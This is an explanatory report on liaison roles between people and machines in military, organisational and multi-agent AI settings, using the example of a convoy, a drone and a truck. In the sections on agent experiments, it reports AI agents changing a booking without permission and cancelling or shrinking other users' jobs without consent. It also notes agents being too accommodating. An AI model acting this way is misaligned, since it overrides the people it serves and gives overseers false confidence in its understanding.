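# Liaison roles between people and machines in joint operations

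## What a liaison between people and machines does

A liaison between people and machines is a person or an AI system assigned to carry context from one side of a joint operation to the other. Context means the facts someone needs to interpret a message or choose an action: the situation, the goal, the limits, and what others are doing. In an invented but ordinary case, the software on a surveillance drone reports a truck driving north, eight kilometres short of a crossing that a military convoy is about to use. The liaison, who attended that morning's meeting with the aid agencies, tells the convoy's commander that one agency's fuel delivery is due on that road and running late, and that the truck could be it. The commander holds the convoy back and asks for a closer look at the truck's markings.

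The drone's report was accurate, but neither its camera nor its map showed the agency's schedule. A commander with only the report would have seen an unknown truck closing on a convoy. The liaison added one fact from the schedule, explained how it bore on the report, and used the word "could" to show that the explanation was uncertain. A closer look was worth asking for only if the commander heard both the explanation and the doubt. The liaison did not fly the drone or decide what the convoy should do.

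### The role and its neighbours

Several other jobs sit close to this one, and in practice people mix them up.

| Role | Job | In the truck case |
|---|---|---|
| Liaison | Carries context between the people and the machines | Connects the late delivery with the drone's report |
| Operator | Directly controls or tasks a machine | Flies the drone lower to see the markings |
| Overseer | Answers for what the machines do, with authority to stop or redirect them | Can call the drone off |
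| Coordinator | Allocates work or resources among others | Decides which drone watches which road |
| Approver | Agrees or refuses at an approval gate, a point where an action waits for a named party's consent | Must agree before the drone leaves its assigned airspace |
| Software interface | Displays data and transmits commands in a fixed format | Draws the truck on a map |

One person can hold two or three of these roles at once, and a small crew may have no choice. But a person is a liaison only if someone has assigned them the job. An operator who happens to mention the fuel delivery has done some liaison work without being a liaison. Nobody gave the operator that job, and nobody will notice if it goes undone when flying the drone takes all of the operator's attention.

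A liaison is harder to distinguish from a software interface. An ordinary interface carries only the kinds of information its designers planned for, so an aid agency's delivery appears on the map only if they planned for deliveries. A liaison works out which facts the other side is missing and supplies them. A program that summarises sensor readings on request is therefore still an interface, even if it writes well, whereas an AI system whose job is to find and fill gaps in each side's information would count as a liaison.

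No single research field covers this work, and it has no standard job title, so a person's title is weak evidence of whether they do it. People do some version of it in air defence, in drone crews (where an intelligence coordinator does part of it), around rescue robots, in hospitals, in Mars rover operations, in robotaxi services and in teams of AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Software can also fill the role. Two decades ago, James Allen and George Ferguson designed software to keep an overall picture of a mixed team's plan and to fit its messages to the receiver, with graphics for a person and a different format for another program. It also reassigned tasks, which makes it a coordinator as well as a liaison.

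### What armies ask of a liaison officer

Armies have described the liaison officer's job in detail. The officer works between two headquarters, with people at both ends, so the role falls strictly outside the definition above but can serve as a model. The US Army's handbook 20-05, the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Commander and Staff Guide to Liaison Function* (2019), lists four functions for the officer: monitor, coordinate, advise and assist.

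A liaison officer monitors the operations of both the sending and receiving organisations and learns how each affects the other, including the working styles of the two commanders. The officer helps coordinate the organisations' current operations and future plans, and advises the receiving unit as its expert on what the sending unit can and cannot do. The officer also assists both commands by passing information between them and by attending boards and planning meetings so that those groups have the facts they need to make decisions.

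The job also includes representing and reporting, which that list omits. A liaison officer is the sending commander's personal and official representative and stays in that commander's chain of command. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *JTF LNO Integration* (2003) is a manual for officers whom the Army, Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force post to a joint task force, a headquarters over units from several services. It makes reporting a standing duty. The officer reports regularly to the sending organisation, keeps a journal of what went in and out, and reports at once if the liaison mission is failing.

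To represent a commander well, a liaison officer has to know how the commander thinks and convey the commander's intent, meaning the result wanted and the reason for it, as distinct from the steps ordered. This knowledge matters most when communications fail. According to Marine Corps University's *Liaison Officers*, a page from a planning course, the commander trusts the officer to make recommendations and estimates at such times. Captain Harrison Morgan, who served as a US liaison in Lithuania, describes such a case for the Modern War Institute. Enemy fire pins down an allied battalion that is opening a lane for American troops, the commanders lose contact, and the American brigade commander turns to the liaison before deciding whether to commit the reserve or try another site.

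A liaison can answer at that moment only because of a lot of earlier, routine work. Morgan advises liaisons to spend little time at a desk and most of their time face to face with counterparts, who will then mention problems that the liaison would never have found alone. This advice comes from one officer's experience outside combat, but it fits a remark by the Air Land Sea Application Center that the real slant on an issue often comes out in side comments and body language, which are lost in a video conference.

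The Center for Army Lessons Learned says that a liaison officer is not a watch officer, a full-time planner or extra help for the receiving staff. Both sides should understand the limits of the officer's authority, which should preferably be written down. Liaison also does not replace the normal command channels. In an example from the Air Land Sea Application Center, a task force's operations chief tells the liaison that a phase of the operation will start at a different time. The liaison passes this on to the parent unit, but the operations chief must still issue the formal order.

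That last rule applies to machines almost unchanged. A stop command or a low-fuel alarm needs its own direct path to the person or machine that must act on it, while the liaison separately explains it.

### When one side is a machine

Much of the rest carries over less well, because the doctrine assumes two headquarters staffed by officers. If a liaison's message puzzles those officers, one of them will show it or call to ask. A machine may give no sign that it can't interpret a message, and it may have no way to ask a question. It also works only from what its sensors pick up and what people have entered. In the truck case, the software reported a truck without noting that its owner was unknown or that it might be important. The liaison alone had to notice what was missing, by comparing what the machine had with what the decision required. A liaison to a machine usually can't rely on questions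 from the other side to help find such gaps, as a liaison officer can.

Of the four liaison functions, advising carries over best from human units to machines. People working with a drone need someone who knows what its cameras can pick out and where its software tends to go wrong, much as a task force needs someone who knows a battalion's limits. Monitoring also carries over, but the methods differ because a machine makes no side comments to overhear. The liaison must instead learn how it tends to behave from logs, tests and earlier missions.

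Representation fits machines less well than a liaison's other functions do, because a liaison officer can ask a sending commander about their intentions, whereas a drone has only a list of tasks. Someone who represents a drone can sensibly present only its status, capabilities and limits, while staying answerable to people. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on mixed teams, observes that an AI system cannot be entirely responsible for decisions or actions, which leaves the team to settle who is.

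Newer AI systems partly close this gap. Lou and colleagues list self-explanation and sustained interaction as characteristics of current agents, so an agent may well respond to an unclear instruction with a question. They also warn that agents can be too accommodating, which gives people false confidence. Such an agent's assurance that it has understood an instruction is therefore weak evidence that it will do what the liaison meant.

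The second difficulty the review identifies is that people often struggle to state their goals explicitly. An officer who has worked beside a commander for a year can infer much of what the commander leaves out, but a machine that receives only the stated part has much less information to infer the rest from.

### Common ground

That officer and the commander share what psychologists call common ground, the things the parties know and know that they all know. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe it as mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs and mutual assumptions, and give the example of two people playing a piano duet. The players must coordinate content by settling on the same Mozart duet. They must also coordinate process by starting and stopping together and agreeing on how loudly to play. Clark and Brennan add that coordinating process requires the players to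 update their common ground moment by moment.

Common ground lets people keep messages short. If the convoy's commander had attended the same morning meeting, the liaison could have said only "could be the late one". A commander who missed the meeting would not understand it. Problems arise when the liaison wrongly believes that the commander was there and sends the short message.

Each party needs to have the fact and to know that the other has it too. Clark and Krych (2004) describe how speakers, as they talk, work with their partners towards a mutual belief that the partners have understood them well enough. Gary Klein, David Woods, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, who study coordination between people and automation, saw a small example during an Army exercise. When a critical event appeared on a large display that the whole staff shared, the brigade commander telephoned one of his staff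 about it because he couldn't tell from the display whether that person had noticed.

How much time and effort such a check takes depends on the medium. Brennan notes in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* that finding out whether someone has attended to a message takes less of both when the two people are together. Over email, people send larger chunks before they check. Many links to machines are probably more like email than conversation, because the liaison loads a long set of instructions and can first see how the machine has interpreted them only when it acts.

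### Situation awareness, and who needs to know what

Situation awareness is each party's own understanding of the world, as distinct from the common ground the parties share. The standard account comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, and Lou and colleagues base their review on it. It has three levels: perception of what is happening, comprehension of what it means and projection of what comes next.

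In the truck case, perception is noticing that a truck is on the road, heading north at 40 kilometres an hour. Comprehension is understanding that it may be an aid agency's late fuel delivery. Projection is predicting that it will reach the crossing in twelve minutes. The drone's software handles perception well and can manage a crude form of projection, since dividing eight kilometres by the truck's speed doesn't require knowing whose truck it is. The liaison's fact contributed to comprehension, which then changed the projection. The calculated arrival time is the same for an aid agency's driver and an attacker, but the aid driver will most likely stop when a soldier waves, and the attacker will not.

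Lou and colleagues quote Endsley's definition of shared situation awareness as the degree to which team members have the same awareness of the things their tasks *jointly* require. By this definition, a good team doesn't need everyone to have the same full picture. The commander, the drone's operator and the drone's flight software must all use the same location for the crossing. The commander also needs to know whose truck it may be. The operator needs to know how low the drone may fly, and the flight software needs that limit as a number. Only the operator has much use for the battery reading until the battery gets low enough to end the search.

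Sending everything to everyone overloads the people who receive it, including liaison officers. The Air Land Sea Application Center complains that parent units too often send their liaison officers voluminous plans and complex briefings when the officers need the broad picture and have no time to dig for it. Tailoring the information requires somebody to judge what each task needs, and that judgement can be wrong. For example, a sensible person would leave an aid agency's delivery schedule out of a drone crew's briefing, though the crew might need it. No rule seems to remove this problem, which is one reason to give the judgement to someone who follows both sides of the operation.

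### The conditions for joint activity

In 2004, Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues set out four conditions for people to act together, then applied them to people working with machines. The parties must agree, often tacitly, to work together. They must also be able to predict one another's actions, be able to direct one another as circumstances change, and maintain their common ground. A liaison helps much more with some of these conditions than with others.

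The agreement requires each party to set aside some short-term aims for the shared goal, help repair misunderstandings, and give a signal before dropping out, as a driver rushing someone to hospital puts on the hazard lights to warn others not to expect normal driving. A liaison cannot enter into this agreement on a machine's behalf. Klein and his colleagues judged in 2004 that no automation in existence or on the horizon could take full part in such an agreement. They thought future agents might join in the way a young child or a novice does, taking words literally and missing nuance. AI systems have changed a great deal since then, so that judgement needs to be tested again for each system.

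A liaison can do some of the upkeep, above all watching for a machine that is dropping out without a signal. The same researchers describe aircraft automation that compensates for ice on a wing without showing the crew. The crew learn of the trouble when the automation is close to its limits, so they take over late and unprepared. A liaison who knew that pattern could warn them earlier, but only if the system reveals the compensation somewhere.

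A liaison can make people and machines more predictable to each other. Airline pilots have been unsure what their flight management systems were doing, why, and what the systems would do next. A person with long experience of a system can often answer those questions, and can also enter the crew's plans so that the machine's next action fits them. But explaining an erratic machine doesn't make it behave more regularly. Klein and his colleagues point out that more adaptable agents may be less predictable. If so, the liaison's experience goes out of date as the system adapts.

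A liaison can help least with directability. Redirecting a machine requires controls that its designers have built, such as limits on its behaviour that people can change while it runs, and a person with the authority to use them. The liaison can see that a change is needed, pass on the new direction and explain the reason for it. But if the control doesn't exist or the overseer is out of reach, the liaison can't redirect the machine, even as the best-informed party in the operation.

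The liaison's role is to maintain common ground, but a liaison provides only a substitute for it. The commander shares common ground with the liaison, who has a working knowledge of what the machine has and lacks, while the commander and the machine may still have very little in common. This works as long as the liaison is present, attentive and right. Some of the liaison's work can be done in other ways. Klein and his colleagues note that organisations with high staff turnover use fixed procedures to make up for missing shared experience, and a liaison who arranges for the agencies' delivery times to appear on the drone's map every morning removes the need for one later explanation. Everything else has to pass through the liaison each time, which takes time and effort on both sides because everyone also has to keep the liaison informed.

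## Deciding whether a dedicated liaison is needed

A less expensive arrangement than a liaison is often enough. The options, roughly from least to most expensive, are fixed procedures, a shared record or display, direct contact, a part-time liaison, a full-time liaison, and a coordinator with authority over the others.

The organisation theorist Jay Galbraith's *Organization Design* (1974) is an influential account of when to move from a simple arrangement to one that takes more resources. Galbraith set out to explain why the uncertainty of a task affects the form of the organisation that does it, starting from Herbert Simon's work on the limits of human cognition. When people know in advance what a job involves, they can plan it and then tell each other very little. The less they know beforehand, the more information they have to exchange during the work. Staff follow rules in the cases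 that somebody foresaw and refer exceptions to a manager. When there are too many exceptions, the manager falls behind and the organisation has to change something.

An organisation can cut the amount of information people need by allowing slack (spare time, spare stock, looser deadlines) or by giving each unit everything it needs to finish its own job. Alternatively, it can handle more information by improving its information systems or by letting people deal with their counterparts in other departments without going up through one boss and down through another. Galbraith called these sideways dealings lateral relations. The simplest is direct contact between two people with a common problem. A liaison becomes economical when the volume of contact between two departments grows large enough for someone to specialise in it. Teams and managers with authority across departments come after liaisons,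 for decisions that contact alone doesn't settle.

Slack is worth considering before any of the lateral relations. The convoy's commander could allow an extra hour at the crossing and wait for any unidentified vehicle to leave. Then nobody would need to know the aid agency's schedule. The drawback is that the convoy could stand still for up to an hour, which may matter little on a quiet supply run but be disastrous under fire.

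### The alternatives, cheapest first

| Arrangement | Enough when | In the truck case |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed procedure | The same few situations recur, and someone can write down the right response | A standing order holds the convoy for any unidentified vehicle near the crossing |
| Shared record or display | The facts change slowly, and people look at the record | The agencies' delivery times appear on the drone's map each morning |
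| Direct contact | Few pairs need to talk, and each party knows whom to ask | The drone's operator phones the aid agency |
| Part-time liaison | Unforeseen questions come up most days but don't fill a day | An officer attends the agencies' morning meeting and does other work afterwards |
| Full-time liaison | Questions come up throughout the operation, and late answers do harm | An officer sits with the commander and follows the drones and the agencies all day |
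| Coordinator with authority | The parties have the facts and still don't agree or don't act | Someone decides whether the convoy or the fuel truck uses the road first |

The order is only a rule of thumb, because writing software to put delivery times on a drone's map may well take more work than making a phone call.

Direct contact between a person and a machine can take very little effort. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents with different amounts of human participation. One task was to move an airline passenger to the cheapest economy flights on the following day. An agent working alone asked no questions, kept the passenger in business class and changed the booking without permission. An agent that could ask about the cabin and the flights got the booking right. When the person led the work, the booking was also right but took 50% more turns. Across all the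 tests, working with a person as an equal partner recovered up to 65.4% of the tasks that agents failed alone, but giving the person still more authority brought smaller gains and sometimes losses.

An organization can create a part-time liaison by moving a few staff. *How Networks Undergird the Lateral Capability of an Organization* (Galbraith, Downey and Kates, 2002) describes an insurance company whose claims staff depended on three computer systems maintained by an IT department in another city. The claims staff sent a work order for every fix, and the two groups argued continually about speed and accuracy. A new head of IT then moved a small group of technicians into the claims office, where they could talk to the staff, watch how they used the systems, and point out when people needed training rather than a new feature. The technicians still worked with the central department on changes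 to the systems. Galbraith and colleagues report that relations improved immediately, but this is an anecdote from a management book, without figures.

Galbraith and colleagues acknowledge that lateral arrangements have drawbacks. Discussions about how to work together take time away from production. People from different departments bring their conflicts with them, and may compromise to stay on good terms without resolving the issue. They also need a wider view of the business than their own jobs require, and they tend to favour their own department unless the organisation rewards them for doing otherwise. In return, managers get time back. Decisions can also become more accurate, because people tend to leave out bad news when they pass reports up a hierarchy.

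### Counting the links

Contact volume depends partly on how many pairs have to communicate. If each of *m* people deals directly with each of *n* machines, the operation has *m* × *n* links. If everyone goes through one liaison, it has *m* + *n*. With 4 people and 9 machines, a liaison reduces the number of links from 36 to 13.

With *m* people and *n* machines, a liaison saves *mn* − *m* − *n* links, which equals (*m* − 1)(*n* − 1) − 1. If there is only one person, the liaison adds a link however many machines there are. Two people and two machines need four links with or without a liaison. Two people and three machines save one link, and the saving then grows quickly, to 23 for the 4 people and 9 machines. By this measure, one person with nine machines has a case for a better display but not for a liaison, though the person may still want help for other reasons.

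However, all 13 links end at the liaison. Each person used to have nine links and each machine four, and now each has one. The traffic does not necessarily fall either. If each of the 36 pairs has one message to exchange every hour, the liaison receives 36 messages an hour and sends 36 on, whereas each person used to deal with nine.

A liaison reduces traffic only if they can merge or drop messages. If the four people each report a fact that all nine machines need, the liaison can combine the four messages and send one update to each machine, so 13 messages replace 36. This works when the same context is useful to many parties. When every pair has separate matters to discuss, the liaison only relays messages, which adds delay, and will soon be overloaded. A liaison's absence also cuts off all 36 pairs, while a broken direct link cuts off one.

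Few operations use all 36 links. If each machine needs input only from its one operator, nine links are enough, and a liaison would raise the count to 13. It is more useful to count only the pairs that exchange something unforeseen.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

Some of the most detailed evidence on whether a central party is worth having comes from AI agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, October 2026) reports what happens when several users must share something scarce. The researchers built 77 scenarios in four environments and ran them with up to five AI models, two from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Alibaba. In one arrangement, a single agent, which they call the coordinator, received every user's request and did all the work. In the others, each user had a separate agent, with or without a channel for messaging the other agents.

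The API key environment has 25 scenarios, in which 4 to 16 researchers leave jobs to run overnight on a shared budget of tokens, the units of text AI companies use to measure use of their models. In one scenario, the jobs need 288 million tokens but the budget is 100 million. Nadia's results are needed for a launch decision on Monday, while Rosa says hers can wait until Friday. Nobody ranks the jobs, so the agents have to infer their priority from remarks like these.

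The merge queue has three scenarios. Four programmers each want a software fix tested and merged before a release deadline, but the shared test machines can't test all four in time.

In each of the clinic's 24 scenarios, an urgent patient calls when every appointment is booked. To succeed, an agent must move someone's routine appointment to make room, then rebook the person it moved. In half the scenarios, the patient gives all the urgent facts in one call. In the other half, the facts are spread over two to five calls, sometimes from a relative who reaches a different agent.

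The personal assistant environment has 25 scenarios, in which 4 to 16 people share a meal order or a booking and one of them has made a request. In one, Darius, who has coeliac disease, asks his colleagues not to spend the team's budget on certified gluten-free dishes for him, because he says two side dishes will make a good dinner. The researchers checked whether the final order followed the request.

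The table gives the results for the two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with separate agents that could message each other. The figures are percentages of the best achievable value in the API key and merge queue environments, and percentages of urgent patients in the clinic. For the personal assistant, they are the percentage of runs that honoured the request.

| Environment | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
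|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Merge queue | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic, facts in one call | 71 | 83 | 85 | 89 |
| Clinic, scattered facts | 70 | 85 | 45 | 60 |
| Personal assistant | 44 | 88 | 37 | 75 |

The coordinator did better than separate agents in every case, but the margin varied widely. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol in the clinic and the facts scattered, the coordinator scored 93% and separate agents 57%. With GPT-5.6-terra and the facts in one call, the scores were nearly equal (89.9% and 89.6%). Without a message channel, separate agents fell to 7% and 2% in the API key environment, and they rarely honoured the request in the personal assistant environment.

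The reasons varied as well. In the API key environment, many agents never did anything. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% as the groups grew from 4 to 16 users. The OpenAI and Alibaba agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with this behaviour usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, probably because at least an agent was setting priorities.

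The problem in the personal assistant was timing, because an agent sees a new message only when its next turn begins. In 94–99% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed it, but that agent had the request in view when it acted in only 47–67%. A liaison can make a similar mistake by recording a message as passed on when the recipient hasn't yet seen it.

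### Adding a team lead

Paliskara and colleagues also tried adding a team lead, an extra agent that directed the others, while each user kept a separate agent. They tested this in three of the environments, and the results differed in each.

In the API key environment, every version of the lead helped at every group size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. A lead told to rank jobs strictly by value beat the coordinator in groups of 4 and 8, but not in groups of 16. The comparison with the coordinator isn't quite fair, because every lead was told to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone". The researchers also had to discard many of the Sonnet 5 runs because of errors at the model providers, including 120 of the 200 four-user runs with the most basic lead.

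A lead without guidance hurt performance in the merge queue. On the hardest scenario, Opus 5 fell from 65% to 38% and Sonnet 5 from 55% to 44%. When the researchers gave everyone the release manager's order of priority and had the lead cut the last fix on the list at the start, both models averaged 97% over the three scenarios. This was higher than the average for the coordinator, which didn't have the order. Each scenario was run five times for these averages.

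In the personal assistant, allowing only the lead to place the order made no difference. When the researchers reran runs that had previously failed, Opus 5 honoured the request in 47% of reruns with a lead and 46% with no change, and Sonnet 5 did so in 29% and 30%. A lead that places the order before reading its messages fails like any other agent.

### Instructions alone, and agents without messages

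The same experiments contain good evidence against using a central party. In the clinic, the researchers kept the separate agents and gave each one a few written rules. Each agent had to act on news about a patient even when it came from another caller, book the appointment before ending the call, and not put off an urgent patient with a waitlist place or general advice. These rules raised success more than merging all the agents into one coordinator did. For Opus 5, success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with the rules and to 84.3% with the coordinator. For Sonnet 5, it rose from 65.3% to 91.8% with the rules and to 74.2% with the coordinator. The coordinator worked without these rules, so it might have done better with them.

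The merge queue results suggest that an unnecessary go-between can do real damage. On the hardest scenario, Opus 5 agents who knew the release manager's order reached 97% with no lead, against 79% for the coordinator. When the researchers added a lead who knew the same order but not the rule about cutting the last fix, the score fell to 45%. Each figure comes from five runs, so the exact numbers could easily change, but a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

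Instructions had to be specific to work this well. Sonnet 5 agents given only the order reached 67% on that scenario, and adding the rule about standing down the last fix raised this to 95%. With a general charter, which asked the agents to agree on an order early and rank the fixes by value per minute of testing, Opus 5 matched the coordinator on the hardest scenario but trailed it by 12 to 14 points on the other two. In the personal assistant, house rules raised the success rate from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5, still far below the coordinator. A check in the ordering software that blocked purchases while the agent had unread messages worked better, rescuing 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs and 62% of the failed Sonnet 5 runs.

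In the clinic, agents without a message channel matched or beat agents that could message each other for four of the five models. Opus 5 scored 81% without messages and 70% with them. The exception was GPT-5.6-terra, which scored 63% without messages and 67% with them. Agents without a message channel could still share information through the patient notes, which they could all read and write. When the facts were scattered, they did worse than the coordinator for every model but Alibaba's.

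The API key agents also had a shared display, but they failed almost completely without messages. Their display listed every job, its owner and its spending, but didn't show what the job was for, whereas the clinic's notes could include why a patient was urgent. This may explain part of the difference, but it's only a guess because the environments differ in so many other ways. If it's right, a shared record can replace a lot of conversation only when people write down the reasons as well as the status.

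### A team of three

A shared record and some approval gates also made the difference in an experiment on mixed teams. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) reports on 1,482 sessions in which an AI agent answered questions about archaeological data, alone or with one or two human colleagues. One question was in which century house sizes and daggers declined together for the second time. One colleague had a background in data analysis and the other in research.

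The researchers simulated the colleagues with the same AI model that ran the agent, and gave each a private description of its expertise. Another AI model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

| Arrangement | Score | Messages per session |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.71 | none |
| Three parties, no structure | 0.63 | 6.1 |
| Three parties, approval gates that the researchers assigned | 0.64 | 6.5 |
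| Three parties, shared memory | 0.69 | 15 |
| Three parties, shared memory and approval gates that the team assigned | 0.76 | 18 |

Adding two knowledgeable colleagues made the result worse. Teams of two scored 0.69 or 0.68, depending on the colleague, so most of the drop came with the third member. In the session about houses and daggers, both colleagues in the unstructured team contributed, but the agent measured the decline with an unsuitable method and nobody kept that method out of the final answer.

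The shared memory was a document that the team wrote before starting and then left unchanged. It recorded who knew what, who should check what, and what evidence the answer required. The team used it to decide which actions needed approval and from whom. In the structured version of the same session, one colleague checked the evidence and the other compared the answer with the question before the agent wrote anything down.

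The gain from 0.63 to 0.76 is about twice the standard error on either score (0.06 and 0.05), so it is suggestive but not overwhelming. The structured team outscored the agent alone by 0.05, which is no larger than a standard error. The safest reading is that structure made up for the drop in score from adding people, and may have added a little more. More communication wasn't enough by itself. In the two-party team with the researcher, shared memory alone nearly tripled the number of messages, but the score fell from 0.68 to 0.64.

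### From coordinators to liaisons

Neither experiment tested a liaison. The coordinator in *Worse Together* saw every request, decided alone and then acted. A liaison only provides that overview, and whoever decides may not use it. In the API key environment, the lead only advised, but it still had the final say because the other agents had instructions to go along with its decisions.

The clinic's records help distinguish failures caused by missing facts from failures to act on them. When the Opus 5 agents failed urgent patients with scattered facts, the agent handling the patient already had all the facts at its last action in 57% of cases. More facts couldn't have helped those patients, so even a perfect liaison could have saved at most 43% of the patients the agents failed. For Sonnet 5, the agent had all the facts in 38% of cases, so a liaison could have saved at most 62%. The coordinator's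 advantage is therefore a poor estimate of what a liaison would add, and the estimate gets worse as agents get better at gathering facts for themselves.

The release manager's order is the closest either paper comes to a liaison's work, because it tells the machines making the choices what a person wants. With it, Opus 5 gained 32 points on the hardest scenario. But the researchers gave the order as a few lines of text before the work began, and it stayed valid until the end. A liaison is justified when context changes during the operation or when nobody thought to write it down, and the merge queue didn't test either case.

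The evidence also doesn't include real people. *Worse Together* used scripts and AI models as the users, and the researchers screened the clinic scenarios for ones that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle, which may favour the coordinator. Simulated colleagues don't get tired of messages, so the results don't reflect the burden that going from 6 messages to 18 would put on three busy people.

### A decision procedure

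1. List the occasions, in past operations or a rehearsal, when one side lacked a fact that the other side had. Note who had it and who needed it. If the list is empty, don't appoint anyone.
2. Strike out the cases that more slack or a cleaner division of the work would have prevented at an acceptable price.
3. If somebody could have known the fact beforehand, put it in an instruction or a shared record, together with the reason and the priority. Where a party has to read something before acting, have the software check that it has.
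4. Count the pairs that still have unforeseen things to tell each other. If there are only a few, give them a direct line.
5. If many pairs remain and the same facts would serve several of them, appoint a part-time liaison. Make the post full-time when questions regularly wait longer than the decisions can.
6. If the parties had the facts and still didn't act, or couldn't agree, a liaison won't help. Write down the priorities first, and if that isn't enough, appoint a coordinator with the authority to apply them.

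In the truck case, the agencies' normal delivery times belong on the map, but someone has to hear about a late delivery that same morning, and it may affect the convoy, the drone crew and the soldiers at the crossing all at once. One officer can handle this by attending the meeting and staying within reach until the convoy has crossed, and can do other work for the rest of the day. If the commander and the aid agency both insist on having the road at noon, the officer can only report the clash, and somebody with authority over the road has to settle it.

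## Where the liaison sits and what it may decide

In the truck case, the liaison worked near the convoy's commander and could only advise. The commander could have put the same officer in the drone crew's control room, or in an office apart from both, and could have let the officer halt the convoy without asking first. Where liaisons sit largely determines what they hear, and their authority determines what they can do about it when the commander is busy or out of reach.

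### Three places to sit

A liaison who sits with the decision-makers hears when their priorities change. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study of pairing soldiers with AI, notes that the best staffs absorb their commander's style and needs over time, which is hard to do from another building. A drone's height, fuel and position fit a fixed format, so they travel over a data link better than a commander's half-finished remark. The drawback is that the liaison sees the machine only through the link. If the link drops or leaves something out, the liaison may keep giving confident explanations based on old or incomplete data.

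A liaison in the crew's room can see which mode the software is in and hear the operator complain that the camera keeps drifting. That helps most when the machine is new or erratic, or when the link is poor. But the liaison hears late about changes to the plan, and a busy crew will be tempted to use the liaison as an extra crew member.

A separate cell can serve several commanders and crews, and neither side is likely to absorb it. But it depends on two links, while the other seats depend on one. If each link works 95% of the time and they fail independently, both are up at the same time only about 90% of the time. The cell also misses side remarks at both ends.

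There is a case for seating the liaison with the decision-makers when the link to the machines is good, and with the crew when it isn't. The liaison's background is a separate choice. For example, someone who has spent years with the machines can sit with the commander and bring knowledge of the machines to the commander's side.

### Four degrees of authority

A liaison who is only allowed to relay information has no say in what follows. This keeps responsibility clear, because nobody should mistake the liaison's message for an order. But a liaison who doubts a report can only pass on the doubt and hope somebody acts on it.

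A liaison with authority to question can ask the crew or the machine how old a position report is, for example, or what the software will do next, and expect an answer. Questions take some of the crew's attention, and in an emergency there may be no time for them. Otherwise they do little harm, so most liaisons should probably have this authority.

Authority to hold lets the liaison delay an action without choosing what happens instead. Whether this is wise depends on how much harm the delay could do. A convoy may lose very little by waiting ten minutes at a quiet crossing, but a crew defending a town against a missile may not have ten seconds to spare. Someone must eventually lift the hold, and that person must know what the machine will do at that moment.

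A liaison with authority to decide saves a step, which matters when the decision can't wait for a second person. But the liaison then has a stake in the decision. An officer who has already ruled a truck harmless, for example, is unlikely to raise doubts about it, so the commander loses an independent adviser.

### The Air Defense Artillery Fire Control Officer

One American officer both relays context and orders missile launches. The officer works with Patriot batteries, each of which has a radar, a control station and launchers for shooting down missiles and aircraft. Friendly aircraft fly in the same airspace but mostly deal with Air Force controllers, so someone has to connect the batteries with those controllers.

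The U.S. Army's *Air Defense Artillery Brigade Techniques* (2016) makes the Air Defense Artillery Fire Control Officer the single point of contact between the Army's missile units and the command post that runs air defence for a region or sector. The officer comes from the missile side, usually after experience as a senior controller in a battery or battalion, but sits with the air controllers, who may be in an Air Force control and reporting centre, in a radar aircraft or on a Navy ship. The officer uses one of the host's consoles and must be proficient on it. At a training course described in DVIDS's *Air Defense Artillery Fire Control Officers integrate air defense in Europe*, students practised with a real Air Force control centre crew.

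On an invented but typical night, the work goes like this:

1. Before the shift, the officer reads the day's list of flights, the rules for the airspace, the orders of both organisations, and the list of places the missile units must protect.
2. During the shift, the officer receives the controllers' picture of the sky and the Patriot battalion's tracks. A track is the record a system keeps of one moving object.
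3. A Patriot radar reports an unknown object close to where the controllers have a tanker aircraft coming home. The officer works out whether the two tracks are the same object.
4. They are, so the officer tells the battalion, by voice and over the data link, that its unknown object is a friendly tanker.
5. Later a hostile aircraft appears. Acting on the guidance of the control centre's senior weapons director, the officer orders the missile units to engage it.
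6. The battalion reports the result and how many missiles remain. The officer passes this to the controllers and adds that the battery protecting an airfield is now running short.

The officer adds context in steps 3 and 6 by matching two incomplete records and explaining what a missile count means for the airfield. In step 5 the officer gives orders, which goes beyond liaison. The post also doesn't fully fit the strict definition because there are people at both ends, with the battery's crew between the officer and the machine.

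The U.S. Army wants a dedicated voice circuit kept open continuously between the officer and the missile units. It also advises against running such coordination circuits over Link 16, a widely used military data link that can carry voice, because a single failure would then cut off both the data and the voice link needed to discuss it.

An ordinary liaison officer stays in the sending commander's chain of command. The fire control officer's team represents the Army brigade's commander at the host's meetings, but during operations the officer works directly under the host's weapons director. That avoids sending a launch decision through two chains when there may be only a minute to act. It also means the officer gets guidance from the Army's headquarters, the weapons director and the regional commander, so those three need to agree beforehand whose guidance takes precedence.

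Qualifications matter more for a liaison with this much authority than for one who only relays information. A host unit may ask for an officer of a certain rank or background, but the Army's rule is that it should never send an unqualified officer just to satisfy such a request.

### The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

The invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows what can happen when these connections are weak. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days, some 60 Patriot batteries, and only nine ballistic missiles for the batteries to engage. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, reports eleven engagements by American batteries. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and two destroyed friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In a third incident,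 the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

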